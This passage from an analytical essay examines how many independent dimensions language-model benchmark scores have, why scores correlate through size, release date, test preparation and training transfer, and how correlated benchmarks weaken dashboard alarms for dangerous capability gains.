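But some of the extra variation is noise. Selecting the top models reduces the differences in general ability but not the measurement error, so error makes up a larger part of the remaining variation. Parallel analysis shows a much smaller increase in the count than the participation ratio does. For the twelve benchmarks, Wang reports one component among all 295 models and two among the top 148. The second component roughly separates tests of reasoning and arithmetic from tests of knowledge and common sense.

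The LiveBench figure for the top half is weaker still, since it comes from only 19 models. With that few models, seven unrelated benchmarks would have a participation ratio of about 5.1, close to the observed 4.74. None of the components passes parallel analysis either, so the table is too small to distinguish seven partly related benchmarks from seven unrelated ones.

Among strong models, even the general factor depends on which benchmarks the analyst uses. Wang found a correlation of only 0.27 between the first component of the six benchmarks in version 1 of the leaderboard and that of the six in version 2, apparently in the same 148 models. The correlation would be much higher if both components measured the same general ability well.

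On the larger leaderboard, as in the smaller collections, the participation ratio rises as the sample is restricted to higher-scoring models. It is 1.78 across all 4,576 models, 2.45 for the top half and 3.94 for the top tenth. Sha and Zhao sorted the models on the same leaderboard by average score and computed the ratio in a sliding window of 500 models, moving up 200 places each time. The ratio was 2.65 among the weakest models, fell to 1.40 in the upper middle, and rose to 2.52 among the strongest.

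The high participation ratio among the weakest models may be partly noise, because such models often score close to random guessing. The low ratio among upper-middle models is harder to explain. Sha and Zhao say that the scores of stronger models become more positively correlated, but models in one window have similar average scores, so one that does better on some benchmarks must usually do worse on others. A low ratio shows only that one component dominates. That component could be a contrast, for example between two groups of related models with opposite strengths, rather than a stronger general factor.

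Preprocessing also seems to matter a lot. Sha and Zhao's last window covers roughly the top 11% of the leaderboard, almost the same models as Wang's top tenth, yet its ratio is 2.52 and Wang's is 3.94. Wang standardizes the benchmarks, whereas Sha and Zhao appear to do so only when checking the trend.

### Why 31 Epoch benchmarks show the opposite

Wang also analyzed 31 benchmarks from Epoch AI's collection, which cover mathematics, programming, images and tasks for AI agents. The participation ratio fell from 7.12 for all 49 models to 5.71 for the strongest 25. Wang describes all 49 as frontier models in the main text, so even the full set covers a narrow range.

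The small number of models does not explain the high figures, because chance correlations in a small sample lower the participation ratio, as they do for random data. With n models, the squared correlation between unrelated benchmarks averages about 1/(n − 1). Going from 49 models to 25 doubles this average from 0.02 to 0.04, which by itself would lower a ratio of 7.1 to about 6.3. The smaller sample could therefore account for roughly half of the observed fall.

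Noise in the scores has the opposite effect, because it weakens the correlations and so raises the ratio. Filling gaps with averages does the same. Wang replaced every missing score with the benchmark's average, which has no relation to how well the model did elsewhere. If half of the scores are missing at random, this reduces a true correlation of 0.7 to 0.35. For 31 equally correlated benchmarks, the ratio would then rise from 2.0 to 6.6, close to the figure Wang found.

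This example doesn't prove that Epoch AI's benchmarks have only two effective dimensions, because their missing scores aren't random and their correlations vary. A collection that includes images and agent tasks is probably broader than six text benchmarks, but we can't tell how much broader from the figure of 7.12. Wang calls the figure indicative, not definitive, and notes that the largest block with no missing scores has only 32 models and four benchmarks.

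### When size passes for capability

In the example of small and large models, size created the whole correlation. A factor analysis of the scores alone would yield one strong factor, which an analyst could easily name "general ability". The scores don't show whether that factor represents a single ability or many separate skills that all improve with model size.

Kearns tried to separate size from capability using 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and 19 tasks from BBH. Kearns first predicted each task's scores from the logarithm of the number of parameters, using an S-shaped curve. Size explained 52% of the variation on Ruin Names, a test of humour, but only 12% on Web of Lies, a set of logic puzzles. Kearns then correlated the parts of the scores that size did not explain.

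| | Original scores | After removing size |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Largest eigenvalue, out of a total of 19 | 11.70 | 9.34 |
| Share of variance in the first component | 62% | 49% |
| Components kept by parallel analysis | 5 | 6 |

Size therefore accounts for some of the agreement between tasks, but not most of it. With 19 unrelated tasks and this many models, the first component would explain only slightly more than 5% of the variance.

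The second step was to fit a model in which size influences several latent capabilities, the capabilities influence the scores, and each score also contains its own error. An ordinary factor model had produced one dominant factor, which held 72% of the common variance and rose with model size. The new model produced three sizeable factors, with 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the single general factor found in earlier studies was a proxy for model size.

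This conclusion goes too far, because the new model not only includes size but also transforms the scores with logits. Kearns fitted a version with the logits but without size, and its three largest factors hold 41%, 37% and 14%. That split is almost identical to the new model's, so including size cannot be what broke up the dominant factor. The transformation probably did, perhaps by changing how the software rotated the factors.

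The new model also had a lower average error than principal components when predicting held-out tasks (1.16 against 1.47), but the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and one task, Temporal Sequences, accounts for 70% of it.

Whether an analyst should remove the effect of model size depends on the purpose. Removing it makes sense for someone choosing between models of the same size. But if a developer makes a model larger and it becomes better at everything, the improvement is real, and a warning system should register it. Removing size would hide the kind of progress that has raised most scores together.

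The correction also can't be made for many leading models, because their developers don't publish parameter counts. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* lists a count for only 13 of its 39 models. The correction matters less when the range of models is already narrow. Wang removed the effect of size from the scores of the 148 strongest models on the twelve benchmarks, and the participation ratio rose only from 4.80 to 5.11.

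### Related models are not separate evidence

Many models on public leaderboards are fine-tunes, which are existing models trained a little further. A fine-tune inherits most strengths and weaknesses of the original. Companies also release models in series, with each version building on the data and methods of the last. A table of a thousand models may therefore contain far fewer than a thousand independent observations.

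The formula for the precision of an average gives a rough estimate of how much correlation within model families reduces the number of independent evaluations. Sha and Zhao used more than 8,400 model evaluations from about 700 families, an average of about twelve per family. If scores within a family correlate at 0.8, twelve evaluations are equivalent to 12/(1 + 11 × 0.8), or about 1.2, independent ones, and the whole collection is equivalent to about 860. The value of 0.8 is an assumption, and families differ in size, but the reduction is large for any high correlation.

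Confidence intervals that don't account for the relationships among models are too narrow. For the correlation of −0.64 between MATH and MuSR, Sha and Zhao give a 95% interval from −0.71 to −0.54, which treats the 188 models as independent. If the models carried only as much information as 20 independent ones, the interval would run from about −0.84 to −0.27. Parallel analysis also fails to account for these relationships, because shuffling each column separately breaks up the model families. The random tables therefore lack the clusters of similar models in the real one, so the limits may be too low and the analysis may keep a component that reflects only similarity within families.

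Related models can also change the count, since a family with many entries gives extra weight to its pattern of strengths. Wang grouped the 148 strongest models into 96 families and kept only the best model from each, which lowered the participation ratio modestly, from 4.80 to 4.33. However, Wang grouped models by the beginning of their names, which would miss renamed fine-tunes. In Sha and Zhao's seven subsets of the six-benchmark leaderboard, the ratio ranged from 1.49 to 2.20, compared with 1.66 for all the models. The leaderboard looks highly redundant in every subset, but the ratio varies enough that its second digit has little meaning.

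### Levels and changes over time

Release date can create correlation in the same way as model size, and it probably did in some of Epoch AI's rank correlations. The same problem arises whenever dashboard users compare lines that have been rising for years.

Suppose two benchmarks measure unrelated skills, and scores on both rise by 20 points a year. Each score also fluctuates independently from month to month, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Over three years, the steady rise of 60 points contributes 60²/12 = 300 to the variance of each score and the fluctuations contribute 25, so the correlation between the scores is 300/325, or 0.92. Over six months, the rise is only 10 points and the correlation is 0.25. The monthly changes in the two scores are uncorrelated over either period.

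A correlation of 0.92 between the levels is therefore very little help in predicting whether an unexpected jump on one line will come with a jump on the other. Predicting that requires the correlation between changes, or between departures from the expected trend.

Both have drawbacks. A change is the difference between two scores and contains the errors of both, so in this example the noise variance doubles from 25 to 50. That noise can hide real shared movements, especially those that develop over several months. Departures from a trend avoid the doubling but depend on the choice of trend. If two benchmarks follow S-shaped curves and the analyst fits straight lines, both may lie above their lines in the same months and below them in others, and the departures will then correlate because the fit is poor.

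*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* removes the trend over time by fitting a straight line to the models' scores on each benchmark by release date. It then analyzes how far each model's scores lie above or below those lines. The 19 models in the main analysis have scores on MMLU, HumanEval, GPQA Diamond, MATH and GSM8K (primary-school arithmetic problems).

Release date explains between 47% and 72% of the variance in each of the five benchmarks. Removing its effect lowers the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77% and raises the participation ratio from 1.23 to 1.61. All ten correlations between the benchmarks remain positive, with an average of 0.71. The paper compares this with an average of 0.82 before detrending, but that figure comes from a different set of eight benchmarks. For the original five, the first component's 90% share implies an average of about 0.88 before detrending.

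The detrended result is fairly good evidence that models scoring above the trend for their release date on one benchmark tend to do so on the others. With five unrelated benchmarks, the first component would usually explain well under half of the variance in a table of this size. But subtracting straight lines may not remove all of the shared trend. In the paper, the best scores on MMLU and GPQA Diamond follow an S-shaped curve more closely than a line. Nineteen models from a handful of developers are also a small sample, particularly since several belong to the same series.

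### Has the general factor weakened?

The "rise and fall" in the title refers to the first component's share across successive release periods. The comparison excludes GPQA Diamond and uses the other four benchmarks.

| Release period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
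| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The samples at both ends are far too small to support a trend. With three models, the first component must explain at least half of the variance. With four models and four unrelated benchmarks, it would typically explain about 60%, close to the 64% in the last period. The paper states that a statistical test is not possible for the last period.

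The paper's strongest evidence for a decline is that the first component's share fell from 92% to 77% between the two middle periods, with GPQA Diamond included and seven models in each period. The paper argues that release dates cannot explain this fall, since each period is short, and attributes it to developers adopting different methods. Restriction of range could explain it equally well. The average score rose from 59% to 80% between the periods, which leaves less room for models to differ. If the standard deviation of general ability fell by 46% and nothing else changed, the first component's share would fall by the same amount as the paper found.

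Other signs of growing specialization are weaker than the paper suggests. It reports that the participation ratio for the five benchmarks rises from 1.3 to 1.9 as newer models enter the table. But the first component still explains 90% of the variance in the final table, so the ratio there can be at most 1.23. The paper also describes a "great rotation" of the general factor when DeepSeek V3 enters the table. The rotation is 6.4 degrees, equivalent to a congruence coefficient of 0.99 between the old and new factors, which by the usual convention makes them the same factor.

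The paper next removes the first component and finds that seven of the ten remaining correlations between benchmarks are negative, with an average of −0.24. This negative average is mostly a result of the arithmetic, though the paper takes the finding as a sign that models gain one ability at the expense of another. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights on the first component, so removing it is almost the same as subtracting each model's average, which leaves scores that add up to about zero for each model. Five quantities of equal variance that always add up to zero have an average correlation of exactly −1/4, whether or not any abilities conflict.

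A pair's correlation can still be informative when it differs clearly from −0.25. The remaining correlation is +0.59 between MATH and GPQA Diamond and +0.53 between GSM8K and HumanEval, which suggests two small groups of related benchmarks. But when the paper analyzes the two middle periods separately, the correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond falls from 0.92 to 0.13. With seven models per period, chance could easily produce a difference that large.

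A change in the spread of scores can look like a change in their structure. Sha and Zhao studied a longer series, the results of 134 AI agents on SWE-bench Verified in order of submission. As the average share of solved tasks rose from 25% to 66%, the participation ratio fell by 28%, which could mean that newer agents differ in fewer ways. But when Sha and Zhao repeated the analysis on the 70 of the 500 tasks whose variance had changed by less than 20% between early and late agents, the ratio moved between 13.6 and 18.2 with no trend. At least part of the original decline therefore came from tasks that nearly every agent had learned to solve.

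## Why the scores move together

Scores on different benchmarks could rise together because language models have one underlying ability, or because developers improve many separate abilities at the same time. Either cause would produce a large first component. If the second explanation is right, past correlations may not hold when developers change what they work on.

### Deep and contingent explanations

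Epoch AI calls the two possible explanations the deep world and the contingent world. In the deep world, a single ability determines how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated, so raising that ability makes the model better at everything. In the contingent world, models have many abilities, and developers must work on each one separately. The scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers improve all of these abilities.

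AI systems have differed in how broad their abilities are. AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models, trained only to predict the next word of web text, outperformed specialized programs on a wide range of language tasks.

Epoch AI leans slightly towards the contingent view because of its second component, on which Claude models score highest. Anthropic has concentrated on programming and multi-step tasks, and its models have not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. Epoch AI does not consider this strong evidence, and part of the pattern follows from arithmetic. The products of the two components' weights on each benchmark must add up to zero, and the first component's weights are all positive, so the second must have some negative weights. The second component will therefore always pair strengths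 in some areas with weaknesses in others, and the data determine only which areas those are.

Developers' spending may be better evidence. Epoch AI points out that developers invest heavily in specialized training material, such as simulated workplaces where a model practises the tasks of one industry. They would have less reason to do so if one ability governed performance on every task. But they might also buy this material if practice in one industry helped in all the others.

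### One correlation matrix, four causes

Psychologists have argued about a similar question since 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He attributed this to a single general intelligence, or g. The first component of human test scores typically explains 40% to 60% of the variance, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*.

In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that the correlations could arise without any general ability. If each test draws on many small, independent abilities, any two tests will have some of them in common. For example, suppose there are five independent abilities with equal variance, and each of five benchmark scores is the sum of four of them, with a different one left out each time. Any two benchmarks share three of their four abilities, so they correlate at 0.75. The first principal component explains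 80% of the variance, although no ability affects all five benchmarks.

Larger numbers of abilities give the same pattern. Suppose that one benchmark draws on a random share p of N abilities and another on a random share q. They have about Npq abilities in common, and the correlation is

Npq / √(Np × Nq) = √p × √q

A single general factor with loadings of √p and √q would produce the same correlation. For example, benchmarks that use 81% and 64% of the abilities would correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and a factor analyst would report loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 on "general ability".

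In 2006, Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation, mutualism, in which abilities start out separate but help one another grow. Suppose each of five abilities ends up at its own independent starting level plus 3/17 (about 18%) of the sum of the other four's final levels. Solving the five equations again gives a correlation of 0.75 between every pair.

Benchmark scores can also have a correlation of 3/4 for contingent reasons. Suppose each score is the sum of the developer's overall effort, with a variance of 3, and an unrelated part, with a variance of 1, that is independent across benchmarks. Any two scores then have a correlation of 3/4, and their common factor is a property of the company, such as its budget.

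If all these quantities follow normal distributions, the means, variances and correlations describe the scores completely, and even scores from an unlimited number of models could not distinguish the four explanations. An experiment could, because the explanations differ in what happens when a developer gives a model extra training in one ability.

| Explanation | Source of the correlation | Effect of training one ability |
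|---|---|---|
| One general ability | All five benchmarks depend on it | All five scores rise equally |
| Overlapping abilities | Each pair of benchmarks shares three abilities | Four scores rise equally and one does not change |
| Mutual help | Each ability helps the others grow | One score rises, and the other four rise 3/8 as much |
| Developers' effort | Some developers work harder on everything | Only one score rises |

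Real cases may be less clear-cut. Even if there is one general ability, a quarter of each benchmark's variance in this example is specific to that benchmark, and training could raise only the benchmark-specific part of a score. A broad improvement is therefore stronger evidence for a general ability than a narrow improvement is against one.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* separates psychometric g, the first component itself, from psychological g, a real capacity that causes the correlations. Thomson's theory and mutualism accept psychometric g but reject psychological g. The same distinction applies to language models, but they differ from human test-takers. Their developers know the benchmarks and optimize for them, and train the models on overlapping collections of internet text. Human g is also more consistent across tests, since general factors from independently built sets of human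 tests correlate above 0.95, compared with 0.27 in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*. The 0.27 is low partly because it covers only strong models.

### More compute with the same recipe

Models in the same family differ in size but share similar data and training methods, so comparing them shows the effect of extra compute with most other choices held constant. Ruan and colleagues estimated training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens, where tokens are the word pieces in the training text. Within each family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, so each tenfold increase in compute added about the same amount to the component. The linear fit explained more than 90% of the variation, even in families trained mainly on code or on many languages.

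The 90% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the 77 models are spread over 21 families, an average of fewer than four per family. With three equally spaced sizes, a straight line explains at least 75% of the variation in scores whenever scores never fall as size increases. Still, the direction of the effect is clear across many families, which counts against the strictest form of the contingent view, in which developers must work for every improvement separately.

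The first principal component of benchmark scores rises with training compute, but this is weak evidence for a single ability, because many separate abilities could also rise with compute. Ruan and colleagues found that the second and third components generally rise with compute as well.

Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, separated two inputs that the compute figure combines, the number of parameters s and the number of training tokens t. They modelled each skill as

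skill = α + β₁ log s + β₂ log t + β₃ (log s)(log t)

The three β values are the same for all model families but differ between skills. The intercept α differs between families and captures everything else a developer does, such as choosing better data. The analysis of twelve benchmarks from the two versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard used three skills, named reasoning, knowledge and instruction following.

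The skills respond to different inputs. Reasoning depends mostly on model size and little on the amount of training text, while knowledge depends strongly on both. Instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of requests and good responses, improves instruction following much more than the differences in size and training text among the models do. But instruction tuning sometimes improves reasoning and sometimes worsens it.

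The same amount of compute can therefore produce different strengths. According to the formula, the best way to maximize instruction following with 10²¹ arithmetic operations is to train a model of only 160 million parameters on about a trillion tokens. Reasoning should be best with a larger model trained on less text. Several abilities that share inputs would explain this better than one general ability does.

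The division into three skills is tentative. With two skills, instruction following merges with the others, and with four, the conclusion about how it depends on model size and training text no longer holds. The estimate of instruction following also relies heavily on a single benchmark, IFEval. However, the effect of instruction tuning is large and has an obvious cause, so it would probably still appear under a different division.

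### Preparation for tests

Developers can also raise a model's score by training it on material relevant to a test, without including the test's own questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They do not regard it as malpractice, as they do leaking the questions, but it can make one family of models look better than another only because the first had more of this training.

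A developer can prepare a model for many benchmarks at once. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that compares web documents with more than 14,000 benchmark examples, trains a classifier to recognize the most similar documents, and filters the whole collection with it. Even the top documents are only moderately similar to the examples, so the method does not select copies of the questions.

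Developers can strengthen or weaken the correlations between scores by preparing their models for particular tests. If some developers prepare for every popular test and others for none, scores will correlate more strongly. If one developer prepares for mathematics tests and another for programming tests, the correlations will weaken and a second factor may appear.

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested what happens when every model has the same preparation. They used 61 openly available models from six families, with at most 14 billion parameters, and 24 benchmarks with at least 1,000 training examples each. They fine-tuned each model separately on each benchmark's training examples, which produced 1,464 tuned models, and tested both the tuned models and the models as released.

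They compared rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The average tau rose from 0.52 to 0.76, so two benchmarks on average ranked about 88% of model pairs in the same order, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

| | As released | After equal preparation |
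|---|---|---|
| Average Kendall's tau | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| First component, all 61 models | 70% | 86% |
| Second component, all 61 models | 13% | 7% |
| First component, 26 Qwen models | 74% | 93% |
| Second component, 26 Qwen models | 9% | 2% |

With equal preparation, the share of variance outside the first component fell from 30% to 14%, and the participation ratio implied by these shares fell from about 2.0 to 1.3. About half of what looked like additional dimensions among these models therefore disappeared. If the first component existed because some developers prepared for everything and others for nothing, equal preparation should have weakened it relative to the others. Its share rose instead, which makes that explanation unlikely.

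The tuned scores seem to agree because they reflect something already present in the models, not because the fine-tuning itself created the agreement. Zhang and colleagues measured how well each model predicted text written in 2025, after all the models had come out. For models without instruction tuning, the ranking on this measure before fine-tuning agreed well with the benchmark rankings after it, with an average tau of 0.78. For instruction-tuned models, the agreement was weaker, at 0.51.

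The experiment is weaker evidence about the leading models. Few commercial developers let outsiders fine-tune their models freely, and most of the 24 benchmarks are multiple-choice tests. None involves operating a computer. The 61 models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, which makes them easy to rank. This range cannot explain the change, because the same models appear in both columns, but it makes the 86% figure too high for models of similar strength.

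Equal preparation may have removed noise as well as unfair advantages. Models that score near random guessing differ mostly by chance, and fine-tuning can spread them out. Zhang and colleagues also dropped five benchmarks on which more than a fifth of the models failed to improve, and one whose original ranking ran opposite to almost all the others. Any of these six could have contained a separate dimension.

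Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, reached a similar result with a different method. They gave a model one test question with its answer, then trained it on the remaining questions without answers, rewarding it for the answer that most of its attempts agreed on. This made the rankings on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, much more consistent.

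They designed the method partly because fine-tuning results depend on the training examples. One small model's accuracy on a mathematics test varied by more than 16% across four sets of examples. This is a reason for caution about the exact percentages Zhang and colleagues report, though both methods show an effect in the same direction.

For a dashboard, the second factor reflects a real difference, because a model that its developer has prepared for office tasks is better at them when people use it. Zhang and colleagues make the same distinction between a model's potential after training and its performance as released. Their result suggests that some smaller factors reflect developers' choices and are therefore likely to change when those choices do.

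### Training in one subject

The most direct way to test the explanations is to train a model in one subject and measure its scores in others. Several studies have done this with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward when its answer passes an automatic check.

Studies differ on whether training a model on mathematics improves its programming. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) found that models trained on mathematics improved by 2.2% on mathematics and 4.8% on programming, while models trained on programming improved by 9.5% on programming and 15.4% on mathematics. But in *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), training on mathematics often made programming worse, and in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), it barely changed programming performance.

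Oddly, both groups in *Breaking Barriers* gained more in the subject they had not trained on, possibly because the models learned a general way of approaching test questions. Wang and Heckel's work supports this suspicion. Versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned for reasoning beat the original by an average of 27% on mathematics tests, but the gap almost disappeared once every version had practised on the test. Versions that had learned from the answers of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, kept their advantage, so familiarity with the test does not explain all such gains.

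Outside mathematics and programming, gains are less common. In *Breaking Barriers*, training on either or both subjects lowered scores on knowledge-heavy tasks by an average of 0.27%. The two studies that found no benefit for programming got different results on logic puzzles. *Can One Domain Help Others?* reports that mathematics training helps, while *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* reports that it makes larger models worse at one kind of puzzle.

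There is also evidence that training transfers more broadly. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), models trained on games improved by 21.8% on algebra, even though they remained poor at the games. *ROSS* (2026) further trained a Qwen model on the model's own solutions to mathematics problems and found gains on every programming and instruction-following test it measured.

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) suggests a reason for the uneven results. Training on other subjects improved models' performance in mathematics, programming and science, but performance in logic, simulation and working with tables improved mainly with direct training. The paper argues that models learn a lot about mathematics, programming and science during pretraining, and that almost any reinforcement learning can bring this knowledge out.

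None of the four simple explanations fits all of these results. We would not expect training in one subject to cause losses in another if models had a single general ability, or training on games to improve algebra if their abilities were wholly separate. The pattern looks more like mutual help, with strong links between mathematics and programming and weak links between either of them and factual knowledge, though overlapping abilities could also produce it. The studies trained different models in different ways, so it is hard to say how strong any particular link is.

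### Tests that nobody prepared for

Epoch AI also proposes testing whether general capability correlates with scores on a benchmark that measures an unusual skill and whose questions are not in the training data. A high correlation would support the deep view, because no developer could have worked on that skill separately.

Epoch AI also sees two problems. Outsiders don't know what the training data contain, so they cannot tell what is unusual for a model. Benchmarks that the best models do badly on also get more attention, which could make separate abilities look more common than they are.

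*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* is probably the closest attempt so far. In it, the average score on three adapted psychological tests correlated strongly with standard benchmarks, but scores on the visual puzzles did not. The study covers only ten models and uses tests that psychologists have written about at length, so it cannot settle the question.

A low correlation would also be ambiguous. Wang and Heckel examined a benchmark on which models diagnose hospital patients from their records. Models scored low without further training because the unfamiliar format hid much of what they could do. After practice, their accuracy was comparable to that of doctors. A more informative experiment would give every model the same short practice on an unusual test and compute the correlation on questions not used in the practice.

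### When developers change course

If redundancy comes partly from developers' choices, it can shrink when they choose differently. In the five-benchmark example, suppose companies begin to specialize, so that the variance of the unrelated part rises from 1 to 3 while the variance of overall effort stays at 3. The correlation between benchmarks falls from 0.75 to 0.5, and the participation ratio rises from 1.5 to 2.5. The share of the fifth benchmark's variance that the other four predict falls from 69% to 40%. Dropping that benchmark as redundant would then lose more information than the old data suggested.

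Funding may also help keep scores moving together. In the contingent world, where developers must pay for each improvement, Epoch AI expects capabilities to keep improving broadly only as long as growth and investment cover the cost. A company with less to spend might keep improving its models at programming but neglect translation, and scores that had risen together for years would diverge.

New factors can also appear where the old data showed none. The ADeLe Team, a group of researchers who rate tasks by the abilities they require, point out that factor analysis cannot find an ability that nearly all models have or nearly all lack, because such an ability creates no differences between them. If no developer has trained models for a certain laboratory skill, for example, no analysis of existing scores will find a factor for it. The team also consider it inconsistent to say that models have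 only one to three abilities and that their strengths are uneven, but the two findings are compatible because the number of factors reflects how many ways models differ from one another, not how many abilities each model has.

The part of the correlation that comes from compute will probably last longer than the rest, at least while developers keep training larger models on broad collections of text. Nobody has measured how large that part is among the leading models. In Kearns's data, most of the correlation remained after removing the effect of size, but the rest could reflect a general ability, better data or the developers' habit of working on everything at once. For example, a correlation between hacking tests and general benchmarks is based on models from companies that developed both skills to similar degrees. It is of little use for predicting the scores of the first model that a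 company trains mainly for hacking.

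## From correlated scores to correlated warnings

An alarm turns a benchmark score into a yes or a no, and alarms on correlated benchmarks tend to match. Agreement among five such alarms is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among five alarms on unrelated benchmarks. A simple model quantifies the difference.

### A shared part and a threshold

Suppose that a dashboard records how far each new model's score lies above the trend for its benchmark, in standard deviations. Each reading has two parts:

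reading = √0.7 × G + √0.3 × E

G is the general factor, shared by all of a model's readings, and E is separate for each benchmark. Both normally have mean 0 and variance 1, so any two readings correlate at 0.7. That is close to the average of 0.71 that *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* implies for five benchmarks after removing their trend over time. An alarm goes off when a reading exceeds 1.28, which happens by chance for one model in ten.

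G can be high for harmless reasons, such as a developer tuning the model for benchmarks in general. Suppose a dangerous change is a gain in ability that adds 2 to every reading. The table shows how often all the indicators agree, with and without such a change.

| | 1 indicator | 5 | 40 | 5 unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All warn, no dangerous change | 10% | 1.7% | 0.23% | 0.001% |
| All warn, dangerous change | 76% | 54% | 30% | 26% |
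| Odds of a dangerous change go up by a factor of | 7.6 | 31 | 130 | 26,000 |
| All silent, no dangerous change | 90% | 76% | 55% | 59% |
| All silent, dangerous change | 24% | 6.8% | 1.5% | 0.07% |
| Odds of a dangerous change go down by a factor of | 3.8 | 11 | 37 | 800 |

Each factor is the ratio of the two percentages above it. An observer who initially thinks a dangerous change is 10% likely should raise that to 46% after one warning and to 77% after five correlated warnings. Five unrelated warnings would raise it to 99.97%. Going from five correlated warnings to forty multiplies the odds by about 4, so the extra thirty-five together provide less evidence than one unrelated warning.

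Correlated indicators also add little evidence when they give no warning. Thirty-five more of them without a warning divide the odds of a dangerous change by about 3.3, while a single unrelated indicator without a warning would divide them by 3.8. These figures assume that the dangerous change raises every reading. If a model improves only at hacking, the lack of a warning from benchmarks that don't test hacking gives no reassurance.

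Combining the readings before setting a threshold doesn't solve the problem, because averaging removes the separate parts but leaves G, and nothing in the readings distinguishes a model with a high G from one with a dangerous gain. An alarm on the average of five readings, set to give false alarms 10% of the time, would detect the general change 84% of the time, compared with 99.9% if the five readings were unrelated. Using forty readings would raise the 84% to 86%, and no number of readings could raise it above 87%.

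Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied this limit in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. They showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the value of each additional source can fall very quickly. For equally correlated sources, the formula for the precision of an average gives the equivalent number when applied to the variation in readings that occurs when nothing dangerous has happened.

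Sources can also depend on one another because they share data, a case that *Combining Overlapping Information* (Clemen, 1987) examines. Suppose two experts each average ten measurements, five of which are the same. Together they have fifteen distinct measurements, but someone who sees only the two averages can estimate no more precisely than with about thirteen, because the averages count the shared five twice. Two capability indices that share some benchmarks have the same problem.

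### One cause, many misses

In the threshold model, the chance that every indicator misses a general change falls slowly as the number of indicators grows. If a single cause can disable all the indicators at once, that chance stops falling almost immediately.

Suppose that each indicator misses a dangerous change with probability 0.2, and that half of this risk comes from a cause that all the indicators share. The shared cause occurs with probability 0.1, and then every indicator misses. In the other 90% of cases each indicator misses independently with probability 1/9, which brings its total back to 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2. The chance that k indicators all miss is therefore

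0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)ᵏ

| Indicators | All miss, with a shared cause | All miss, if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 11.1% | 4% |
| 3 | 10.1% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 10.002% | 0.03% |

A second indicator usefully raises the chance of detection, a third adds about one percentage point, and the rest add almost nothing. An analyst who assumed the indicators were independent would underestimate the chance that all five miss by a factor of about 300. Halving the probability of the shared cause would raise the chance of detection more than adding any number of indicators of the same kind.

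Pairwise correlations would not reveal this limit. The misses of any two indicators correlate at 0.44 in this example and at 0.47 in the threshold model. Yet all forty indicators miss the same change 10% of the time in this example, compared with 1.5% in the threshold model. To tell the two cases apart, an analyst would need records of which indicators missed each of many real changes.

A recent dispute about Claude Mythos Preview gives an example of a shared cause. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains why some people thought the model was no better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Some of the tests had used an early version of the model, which was close to GPT-5.5, rather than the much stronger version that Anthropic gave its partners in April. Further tests on the early version would have missed the improvement, no matter how many were run.

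The test set-up can have the same effect. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task when it measures their progress at hacking. AISI acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. In other experiments it allows up to 100 million tokens, and performance would probably still improve with more. The limit keeps results comparable over time, but it lowers scores on every task.

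False alarms can have a shared cause too. The Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizons both began rising faster in 2024. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a common measurement error could explain both accelerations. People design benchmarks to separate current models from one another, so a change in how they do this could make both measures accelerate at once. Such an error has not been demonstrated, but the possibility is another reason, besides their shared data, to doubt that the two measures confirm each other.

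### Benchmarks as a sequence of difficulty levels

Benchmarks that measure the same ability can still set off alarms at different times if they differ in difficulty. For example, three invented benchmarks might have difficulties of 130, 144 and 158 on Epoch's scale, each with a slope of 0.2 and an alarm that goes off when the best model scores 50%. If the best model's ability starts at 130 and rises 14 points a year, the alarms go off at the start, after one year and after two years.

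| Time | Capability of the best model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 130 | **50%** | 6% | 0.4% |
| 6 months | 137 | 80% | 20% | 1.5% |
| 1 year | 144 | 94% | **50%** | 6% |
| 18 months | 151 | 98.5% | 80% | 20% |
| 2 years | 158 | 99.6% | 94% | **50%** |

One number per model determines every score in the table, and a factor analysis on the logit scale would find only one factor. But the three alarms go off a year apart, so they give three separate warnings about the same ability. If the medium alarm had gone off after eight months, the observer would have known the pace was 21 points a year and could have expected the hard alarm eight months later. Three equally hard benchmarks would have given all three warnings at once and none afterwards.

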